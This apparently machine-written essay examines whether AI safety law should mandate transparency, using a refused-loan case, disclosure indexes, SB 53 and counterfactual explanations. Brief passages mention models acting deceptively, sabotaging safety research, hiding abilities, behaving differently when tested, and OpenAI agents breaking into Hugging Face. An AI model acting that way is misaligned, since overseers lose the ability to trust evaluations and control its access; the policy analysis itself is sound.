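# Whether AI safety rules should require transparency, and how visibility affects the detection of harm

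## What transparency, explanation and detection mean

AI transparency means making information about an AI system, its makers or its effects available to someone outside the organisation that runs it. Governments can leave this to the organisation or impose a transparency mandate, which is a legal duty to make specified information available to a specified audience. People who want such mandates in safety law usually argue that people can detect and correct what they can see. Some critics doubt this, while others accept it but worry about what disclosure gives away. The debate concerns whether a safety regime must require AI decisions to be visible and explainable, whether visibility in fact leads anyone to detect harm, and what firms and governments may keep secret.

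A refused loan is an ordinary case that raises most of the difficulties. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2026), the record of a meeting of regulators, firms and academics in Singapore, describes an applicant called Alice who gives a bank all the information it asks for. The bank's AI system assesses her application, and the bank rejects it without giving a reason. She does not know what counted against her, so she cannot improve her chances next time. If the system picked up a bias from its training data, it will also keep treating other applicants unfairly.

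### What the bank could show, and to whom

At a minimum, the bank could disclose that an AI system made or helped make the decision. It could also tell Alice why it refused her. That would be an explanation, meaning an account of why a system reached a particular decision, in terms a person can understand. US lenders already have to give applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal, a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines in detail.

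*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an example of a fuller explanation, which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote for one case from a dataset of German loan applicants. The applicant learns that the lending model put the credit risk at 70%, and that approval required 25% or less. According to the explanation, the length of the loan was the biggest factor, the applicant's credit history helped, and requesting a term closer to 18 months would help most in a future application.

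Outcome data (figures on what a system decided, how often it was wrong and for whom, over many cases) can reveal things that no individual explanation contains. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 loans from a US online lending platform. Loans to women earned the platform 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. The researchers traced part of the gap to a model that overestimated women's risk of default, so women paid somewhat more than their risk justified. The same model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, who got relatively favourable rates. A woman could not have noticed these patterns from an honest explanation of her own loan terms.

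The bank could also disclose how it built and tested the system, including which data it used, which facts about applicants the model uses, and whether anyone checked for discrimination before it went live. It could disclose what has gone wrong since, such as complaints, errors and corrections. It could also grant access, which lets outsiders examine the system or its data themselves instead of relying on the bank's description. Coots and colleagues had this kind of access, but not all they wanted. The platform withheld its risk score, so they had to build a substitute model from the same inputs and infer that the original made the same mistakes.

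Who receives the information matters just as much. Alice wants to know why the bank refused her and whether she can contest it. A regulator or an auditor wants to know whether the bank treats whole groups of applicants lawfully, which letters to individual applicants will not settle. Members of the public, including journalists and researchers, may be asking whether software should be deciding loans at all. Competitors would like to have the model. Nobody proposes disclosure for their benefit, but they can read whatever the bank publishes, and Chen notes that a skilled outsider might reconstruct a model from what its makers reveal. This has led to interest in limited disclosure, which means giving information to a regulator, court or auditor under confidentiality instead of to the public.

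The claim "The bank's AI is transparent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what information is available and to whom. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) builds a formal theory on this point. It treats transparency as a relation between a system and a person in a given role. The system is transparent to that person to the degree that its structure can settle their legitimate questions. The paper applies the theory to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adoption. In such a process, a rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks where the scores came from, and an auditor asks whether all candidates were treated equally. Answering one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered. Some questions may have no answer anywhere in the system, in which case clearer writing will not help.

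Standards bodies also treat transparency as dependent on the audience. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sorts information about AI by its relevance to the aims of different parties. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from the engineers' association IEEE, summarises an IEEE standard that sets out five levels of transparency separately for each audience.

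Some evidence suggests that the choice of audience matters in practice. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Among the builders, 53% felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of the users. Many respondents came from an online panel and personal contacts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between users and the other two groups is large, and it runs in the direction one would expect if technical people design disclosures mainly for other technical people.

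### Why transparency is not explainability

Transparency concerns who receives what information. Explainability is narrower and concerns whether anyone can give an understandable account of why a system produced a given output. A system can have either one without the other.

Suppose the bank uses a very simple model that multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The bank could publish every weight, but Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) point out in *Get Your Act Together* that the list would probably mean nothing to a layperson, and this is about the easiest kind of model to understand. The neural networks behind much of current AI contain many millions of learned numbers. If a bank published all of them, it would disclose its model in full, but its audience could not understand it.

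The reverse can also happen, and one lender's case comes close to it. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, which it denies (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the settlement, the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, one of Earnest's early models was a scorecard for which staff chose the variables and weights. The company was therefore in a good position to know what went into a score. Until September 2017 one variable was the average rate at which former students of the applicant's college defaulted on their loans. Yet when employees turned someone down by hand, they had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of that menu left out some of the educational variables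 that the models used. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another, so an applicant could receive a clear and specific explanation that was wrong.

Later Earnest used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes this model produced no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had declined the application without knowing how it had reached that decision. By this account, Earnest at one time had reasons that it did not pass on, and at another time could not find them. A duty to disclose would address the first problem. Before it could disclose reasons in the second case, the company would need a system that somebody could explain.

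Part of the confusion comes from professional habit. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that researchers who work on explaining AI tend to treat transparency as a property of the algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a quality of the dealings between a system and the people around it, and value it mostly as a means to other things, such as holding someone accountable. A lawyer and an engineer can agree that Alice's bank must be transparent and still have quite different tasks in mind. The engineer may well use a post-hoc explanation, which can misstate what the system did because a separate method produces it after the decision instead of taking it directly from the system's own workings.

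### Detection as a chain

Detection means that someone able to act learns that a harm has occurred and that an AI system contributed to it. The harm has to leave a trace, and someone has to see it, recognise it as a sign of harm, and connect the harm to the AI system. That person must be able to act or to reach someone who can.

If each step has some probability of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeeded, then the probability of detection is the product of all five:

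P(detection) = p(trace) × p(seen) × p(recognised) × p(traced to the AI) × p(able to act)

As an illustration, if each of the five steps works 80% of the time, about a third of harms are detected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one step works only 1% of the time, at most 1% of harms are detected, however well the others work. A mandated disclosure usually strengthens one or two steps, so it achieves very little if a different step is failing.

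Sociologists of law have described a similar chain. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) identifies three steps by which an injury becomes a legal dispute. A person must recognize the injury (naming), hold somebody responsible (blaming) and ask for a remedy (claiming). Only a small fraction of injuries get that far, and most drop out early. For example, shipyard workers with asbestosis who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. The disease became grounds for compensation only when they came to see it as a problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of filters between an AI harm and its appearance in a public database, and also holds that the losses multiply from stage to stage.

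Suppose Alice would have repaid the loan. The bank never finds out, because it never lent her the money. When a lender wrongly trusts someone, the default appears in its books, but a wrongful refusal leaves no such record. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender, covering 390,644 applications from 2012. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them, or 86%. Its records show that 8,644 of the 53,367 loans it made ended in default, but they contain no repayment data for the rejected applicants. It is hard to infer how those applicants would have repaid from the borrowers' records, because just over half of all applications came from people who had a credit score below the lender's minimum or no comparable score on record, and LendingClub lent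 to nobody in either group. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank with the same problem. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and rejected the people it thought most likely to default, so its borrowers' repayment records are a poor guide to how the rejected applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers who tested credit models only on approved applicants got a distorted picture of how accurate and fair the models were.

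Alice sees only her own refusal, and she may well think it was deserved. An explanation could help her, particularly if it reveals a plain mistake such as the wrong income on file. If she suspects unfairness, she still has to connect it to the AI system, which is hard if nobody has told her the bank used one. She can then complain, but she cannot make the bank open its records. A regulator may be able to. In Earnest's case, the Attorney General's Office cited the company's internal chat messages, which no applicant would have seen.

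Different disclosures solve different problems. A notice that the bank uses AI helps Alice to place the blame, and outcome data can help a regulator recognise a pattern across thousands of applicants. Neither can supply the missing repayment record for someone who was refused a loan. The settlement with Earnest requires the company to keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the decision for every application, and the repayment history for every loan. Even these fairly demanding terms don't reveal which applicants were wrongly refused. To find them, a lender would probably have to lend to some applicants its model would reject, or learn how rejected applicants fared with other lenders.

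### Conspicuous and structural harm

Conspicuous harms can be detected and investigated with almost no help. They are sudden, can be dated, and have identifiable victims and an identifiable cause. When a self-driving car kills someone, the victim, time, place and vehicle can be identified, and a regulator investigates. Mengesha and colleagues give a crash of this kind as an example of what incident databases are likely to record.

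Structural harm arises when many decisions, systems and institutions combine, often without any single faulty act. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measures an example, using records of about four million job applications to 156 employers that all screened applicants with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. The researchers also calculated that every applicant, including these, would have passed at least one of the vendor's models. No employer need have done anything unusual, and none could have seen the pattern in its own files, because finding it required following the same applicants across employers. Critics argue that current safety rules leave this kind of harm largely unaddressed.

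Some harms fit neither definition. If only Alice's bank misjudged her, the mistake is neither conspicuous nor structural, and she can apply to another bank. But if that bank has bought the same model, it may misjudge her too. It may still have had good reason to buy the model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even though the algorithm is more accurate for any one firm alone.

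## The argument for requiring transparency

The argument for a transparency mandate has five premises, although people who make it often leave some of them unstated:

1. Nobody corrects a harm that nobody has detected.
2. The people who could detect harm from AI systems lack the information they would need.
3. Firms will not volunteer enough of it.
4. If the law makes firms disclose it, the information will reach someone able and willing to act.
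5. The gain will exceed the cost.

If all five are true, a government has good reason to mandate transparency. They do not quite show that a safety regime *must* include such a mandate, because another policy might protect people just as well.

### Whether someone has to detect the harm first

The first premise is nearly a truism, but it has exceptions. A bank might replace its lending model to save money and, by luck, remove a bias that nobody had noticed. More importantly, regulators prevent plenty of harm without detecting it case by case. California's building code limits the gaps in railings so that toddlers cannot slip through, and nobody finds out which toddlers it saved. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of foresight in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that policymakers may act on predictions as well as on observed harms, since nobody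 needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it could do.

Still, people can only foresee what they understand. Bommasani and colleagues write that the building code reached its present form "through significant trial and error", and AI has had much less of that. The premise therefore holds for harms that nobody predicted, which may be numerous with a new technology. It also implies less than it seems to, because people can detect a harm and leave it uncorrected for years. Researchers had robust evidence in the 1950s that smoking was linked to lung cancer, but the first US regulation came in 1966 and required a one-line warning on the packet.

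### What outsiders do not know

AI regulators face what an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on thin evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur first. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to produce the missing evidence. Developers would publish what they know about their models' risks and how they address them, outside researchers would get access to the models, and governments would collect reports of harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues call this "trust but verify" because it relies on developers' expertise but has others check their claims.

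California put a version of the idea into law in 2025 with SB 53, which requires disclosures from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies and a first step that others should follow. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second builds on the first more than it independently confirms it.

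On this view, a disclosure can succeed even if it prompts no corrections this year, as long as it helps someone write a better law later. This makes a mandate easier to defend, but it also makes the defence harder to test, because supporters can always reply that the evidence is still coming in. A reasonable test would be whether later rules use anything that firms disclosed under the earlier ones.

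Bommasani and colleagues point to tobacco and oil companies that knew more about harm than they told the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. But the history of tobacco also supports the objection that outsiders can detect harm without a company's files. Independent researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by studying what happened to smokers. The American Cancer Society, for instance, reported in 1954 that smokers had a 52% higher death rate, using data the companies could not keep to themselves.

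AI firms can often hide harm. Only Alice's bank holds a full record of what its model decided, and some uses of AI leave almost no trace outside the company. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Outsiders probably couldn't learn about this use without such disclosure.

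A harder objection is that the firms may not have the information either, just as Alice's bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers cannot fully understand their models' risks on their own, and they propose letting more people look. Companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that would expose flaws, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for independent evaluators. This is a good reply, but it requires more than disclosure. Developers would have to let outsiders test their products, and Alice's bank would have to start collecting data it has never had.

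### What firms publish voluntarily

The best evidence on whether firms voluntarily disclose enough information comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began scoring AI companies in 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, that people use to build other products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

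Seven companies reported on their own practices, half as many as the year before. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with an AI agent's help. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only three published evaluations of how well their safety measures work. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

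The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the drop in 2025 is not good evidence that transparency collapsed, because the researchers changed the index that year. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added four companies that all scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they alone account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

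Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy that went into its model, but it has since stopped doing so. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5, despite public commitments to release them.

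An opponent of mandates can point to IBM, which disclosed nearly everything the researchers asked about and even lets outside parties such as auditors examine its training data. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which often want to know what is in a model before they build on it. Publicity also seems to encourage disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

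But the customers who can insist on disclosure are not usually the people at risk. Alice does not buy the bank's model, so nobody is competing to reassure her. Firms also have reasons to withhold some of what outsiders most need to know. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and reporting a model's dangers may help a future plaintiff. EU rules for these models took effect only in August 2025, while the researchers were scoring the companies, so the results roughly show what firms disclose when they aren't forced to. The premise that the largest developers won't volunteer enough information looks right.

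The index is limited as evidence for a safety mandate because it measures how much companies publish. Nobody has shown that people detect more of the harm done by a company that scores 95 than by one that scores 35.

### Whether anyone acts on what firms disclose

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil analysed 18 policies that used disclosure to change behaviour. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, draw on their account of when disclosure works. The information has to change what its users do, and their response has to change what the firm does in the way the policy intended. Suppose the law made Alice's bank publish its model's error rates. Applicants would have to understand the figures and apply elsewhere. The bank would have to notice and improve the model instead of changing what counts as an error. Fung, Graham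 and Weil found that public disclosures often fail because the information is poor or firms find loopholes.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned more generally whether transparency for its own sake is an effective way to hold anyone accountable for algorithms. As their title suggests, people can look at a system without understanding it. In the chain of detection, publication helps someone see a trace of harm, but it does much less to help them recognise what they are looking at and doesn't give them the power to act.

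Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in current laws on AI training data, each of which makes disclosure fail at a different step. The first, which they call the specification gap, is a mismatch between a law's goal and the disclosure it requires. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works. A novelist who wants to know whether the data includes her novel would need to be able to search it for a particular text, and no current policy requires developers to allow that.

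The second is the enforcement gap. Nutrition labels on food, to which advocates often compare AI disclosure, are a discouraging model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

AB 2013 looks weaker still. It names no enforcement agency and caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of some transparency duties. A developer that discloses its use of copyrighted books may also face a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine for not disclosing it.

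The third is the impact gap, in which firms disclose accurate information and nothing improves. US home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not curb predatory lending. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting is less risky for companies. Consumers also need an alternative to switch to, and people who dislike training on internet data have none if every good model was trained on much of the internet.

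Shen and colleagues still support mandates. They recommend that each disclosure serve a clear objective in a standard format, and that one properly funded agency enforce it. They would design the documents for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can read them, rather than expecting ordinary consumers to do so. Rishi Bommasani is a co-author of this paper as well as of the index and the California report, so the criticism comes from people who favour disclosure. The paper's proposals are sensible, but they make the fourth premise conditional, because disclosed information reaches someone able to act only under some mandates. The history of food labels suggests that legislators should not assume it will.

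### OpenAI's published promise

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project tried to act as such an intermediary. OpenAI publishes a Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. As Fortune (2026) reported, the framework requires special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, and that it had therefore broken SB 53, which holds developers to the frameworks they publish.

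OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy.

Publishing the framework partly worked. OpenAI released the model on 5 February, and by 10 February a small outside group had spotted an apparent gap between what the company had promised and what it did, and had prompted a public response. Without a published framework, the group would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct against.

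But the group could not settle the matter. OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence and was also interpreting it. Whether the model has long-range autonomy is a factual question that OpenAI is in the best position to test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report in question, says the model can take on "long-running tasks", which may or may not mean that it has long-range autonomy.

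In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models used at large scale inside the company. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems could probably have found out which safeguards were running, but people who had only the published documents were still arguing about it five months later.

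### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Nobody has measured how much transparency helps, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that its effects are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect. They argue instead that AI firms could publish more without giving up something else of value, such as security or privacy. Firms already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing it would add little burden, and they can give commercially sensitive details to the government alone. Wan and colleagues offer some support for this. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, but both disclose enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the point for it in Wan and colleagues' scoring.

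This is a decent argument for cheap disclosures, but those are often the least informative. A summary of training data is cheap, but the novelist couldn't use it to find out whether her book is in there. She could find out by searching the data, but Shen and colleagues warn that such access is costly and may reveal how a company trains its models. The last two premises therefore conflict, because the disclosures that best equip someone to act also tend to cost the most. Officials who check paperwork to enforce the rules also have less time to investigate worse conduct.

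IBM's score of 95 is weak evidence that companies at the frontier could disclose everything without serious commercial harm. IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and it probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than those companies do. The developers of the models that outside analysts believe used the most computing power also say the least about how much they used. An advocate therefore has to argue for each disclosure separately. The argument is easier to make for a record of errors that a firm already keeps than for the contents of its training data.

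### A sealed system and an open one

Two hypothetical banks use AI to decide who gets a loan. The first lets no outsider inspect its model and gives applicants no reasons for its decisions. However, it publishes an audited record of what the model predicted, what the bank decided and who repaid, broken down by group. It also lends to a random sample of people the model would refuse, so that it can estimate how many of its refusals are wrongful. The second bank lets anyone download its model and get an accurate explanation of any decision, but nobody records what happens afterwards.

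Suppose both models overestimate women's risk of default, as the model on the US lending platform did. At the first bank, a regulator can see that women repay more often than the model predicts, and can order the bank to fix the model without learning why it was wrong. At the second bank, a researcher can test the model on thousands of invented applicants and discover that it rates women as riskier than similar men, but cannot tell whether the rating is wrong because there are no repayments to compare it with.

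The open system does better in other cases. A reader of the second bank's model could see that it penalises applicants for the default rate at their college, as Earnest's once did, and could object before the bank made any loans. A record of outcomes is also poor protection against rare disasters. Suppose a system has run n times without a disaster, and each run has the same independent chance p of causing one. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/n.

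After 10,000 runs without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A lender would be happy with that error rate. But if people used a system a million times a day, the same rate would mean 300 failures a day, each of which could kill someone. When failures could be fatal, it makes sense to want some view of how the system works before anyone relies on it.

For common harms like misjudged loans, people can detect a problem without an explanation of how the system reached its decisions, but they still need information about the results. The first bank keeps its model secret but publishes its results, which is a form of transparency. That record would be of little use if no auditor could check it against the bank's books. The comparison gives a reason for safety rules to require outcome data before they require explanations. Whether the bank still owes Alice an explanation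 is a separate question.

### Liability, licensing and performance standards

The usual ways a government could try to protect people without a transparency mandate also require information from firms, although the public does not always have to see it.

Liability law makes firms pay for the harm they cause and lets them decide how to avoid it. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but only once somebody has sued, and a victim who does not know about the harm will not sue. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the tobacco companies knew, but the 1998 settlement came more than four decades after the early studies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. A legislature could make the bank prove that it had treated Alice fairly, instead of making her prove that it hadn't, but she would still need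 some reason to suspect the bank.

Licensing requires a firm to get permission before it sells a product. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency evaluates toxicity studies before it allows a pesticide onto the market, so farmers do not have to understand toxicology. The agency can also re-evaluate the pesticide later. A licensing regulator needs more information than most public disclosure laws require, and needs it sooner, but it can keep much of it confidential. The weakness of licensing is that it relies on the regulator's judgment. Shen and colleagues observe that government agencies have few if any AI experts, and outsiders will struggle to notice mistakes the regulator makes in private.

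A performance standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a law could forbid lending models from overestimating any group's risk of default by more than a set margin. The sealed bank could comply without revealing its model, as long as an inspector could check its records. Someone would also need to know what margin to set, and that knowledge usually comes from studying past harm.

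Standards work best when inspectors can measure the result for themselves. California limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and anyone with a tape measure can check it without asking the builder for information. AI has no equivalent test yet. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc" and cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them. A model might therefore pass an inspection and behave differently afterwards. To rule that out, an inspector would need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which usually only the company that runs it has.

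## Whether people are owed an explanation of an AI decision

Suppose auditors have found that the model Alice's bank uses predicts defaults accurately for every group of applicants. Suppose too that the model correctly predicted Alice would default. Explaining why the bank refused her a loan would expose no error. Some philosophers think the bank would still owe her an explanation, and European law gives many people in her position a right to ask for one. If those philosophers are right, there is a case for requiring explanations even if explanations are a poor way to detect harm.

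### Knowing the rules

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. K. cannot obey rules he does not know, and he cannot show that anyone has misapplied them. Vredenburgh thinks opaque algorithms put ordinary people in a broadly similar position, and argues roughly as follows:

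1. People have a right to a protection if it guards an important and widely shared interest against a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and costs no more than everyone could reasonably accept.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and contest mistakes.
3. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
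4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

It follows that people have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh limits the second premise to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private firms that control access to important goods. A bank probably qualifies, but a music app doesn't.

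The argument applies to Alice even though the model was right about her. She needs to know the rules to decide whether to pay off her debts or give up on the loan, and she needs a way to check whether the bank made a mistake, even if it didn't. One could call her inability to plan a harm in itself, but it would not appear in the bank's outcome data.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. Nobody explained why, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on this limited evidence, which seems to have been enough.

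Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer, and would not see what was wrong with such a test unless the employer had to say why it used one. That is plausible, but the story also suggests that Behm needed a lawyer more than an explanation. Vredenburgh partly accepts this by adding that people should have free experts to interpret explanations and argue on their behalf, as caseworkers sometimes do for welfare claimants.

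The fifth premise also has problems, because an explanation simple enough for Alice to follow may omit what mattered to the decision, and a detailed one written for her may cost the bank too much. Vredenburgh responds by proposing a weaker requirement. The bank would describe its general rules, the reasons for them, and what usually helps people repay, but it would not have to reconstruct each decision.

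A general description of how an algorithm works can help people challenge its decisions. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then had no work, the algorithm would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge false debts without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case. Vredenburgh would forbid some opaque systems when the stakes are high and nobody can describe the rules well enough for people to follow them, particularly systems that impose harms or control what people are entitled to.

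Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a worse way to get people what they need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think this happens too rarely to support a right. This is a good reply to anyone who values explanations only for catching errors. It is weaker against the argument that explanations help people plan, though a published list of lending criteria might help Alice plan better than a letter would, because she could read it before she applied.

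Another objection, made by Cordasco and Véliz in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, is that requiring truthful, checkable reasons makes decisions less accurate when nobody can state the criteria in advance. An experienced investor, for example, might recognise a promising company without being able to say how, and would probably choose worse if every choice needed a reason others could verify. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular cases. Routine lending is less open-ended, since the bank at least knows it wants to predict repayment. Vredenburgh's argument therefore looks fairly strong for credit and welfare, but it does not show that people are owed an explanation of every AI decision.

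### The smallest change that would have got Alice the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose a more personal explanation that is also easy to produce. A counterfactual explanation tells people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have altered the decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have agreed if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant then knows what income to aim for and can check whether the bank has the right income on file. The bank can give this explanation without revealing, or even understanding, how its model works.

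To find the change, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x but gets the score y′ needed for approval. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d is the distance between the two applicants. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises straying from the real applicant. The computer increases λ until the imaginary applicant's score is close enough to the target.

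Suppose Alice earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, and her bank uses this rule, with amounts in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debt

She scores 30 − 20 = 10, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 25. She could reach 25 by earning £45,000 (45 − 20 = 25) or by cutting her debt to £2,500 (30 − 5 = 25).

The change in debt is smaller in pounds, at £7,500 against £15,000 for income. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ on it. If this is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, the income change has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5 and the debt change 7.5/3 = 2.5. The income change is then smaller, so the bank would tell Alice that she needed to earn more.

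Both explanations are true, but paying off £7,500 may be much easier than finding a job that pays 50% more. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest offering people several counterfactuals. Their method also treats each fact about a person as independent of the others, so it would not account for any money Alice had to borrow to train for the better job.

A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is fair. Suppose the bank takes 5 points off anyone who went to Alice's college, and that her debt is £7,500 instead of £10,000. She scores 30 − 15 − 5 = 10, and she would again need to earn £45,000 (45 − 15 − 5 = 25). The bank could send her the same letter. She would not learn that someone with the same debt from another college needs to earn only £40,000, so she would see no reason to object.

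Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then asked what would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. For the three white students, the answer was a different exam score. For the two Black students, it also included being white. A white student could easily have concluded from this explanation that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias, which supports asking for outcome data as well as explanations.

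Counterfactuals help people plan and catch factual mistakes, but they are little help to someone who wants to dispute the rule, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to give the reasons for their rules too.

### Whether people ask more of machines than of officials

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who demand to see inside an algorithm overestimate how well they understand human decisions. A loan officer, for example, might turn down an applicant because she looks scruffy and sincerely tell her that the problem is her debt. Officials act on hunches, mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, but nobody asks them to describe the brain activity behind their decisions.

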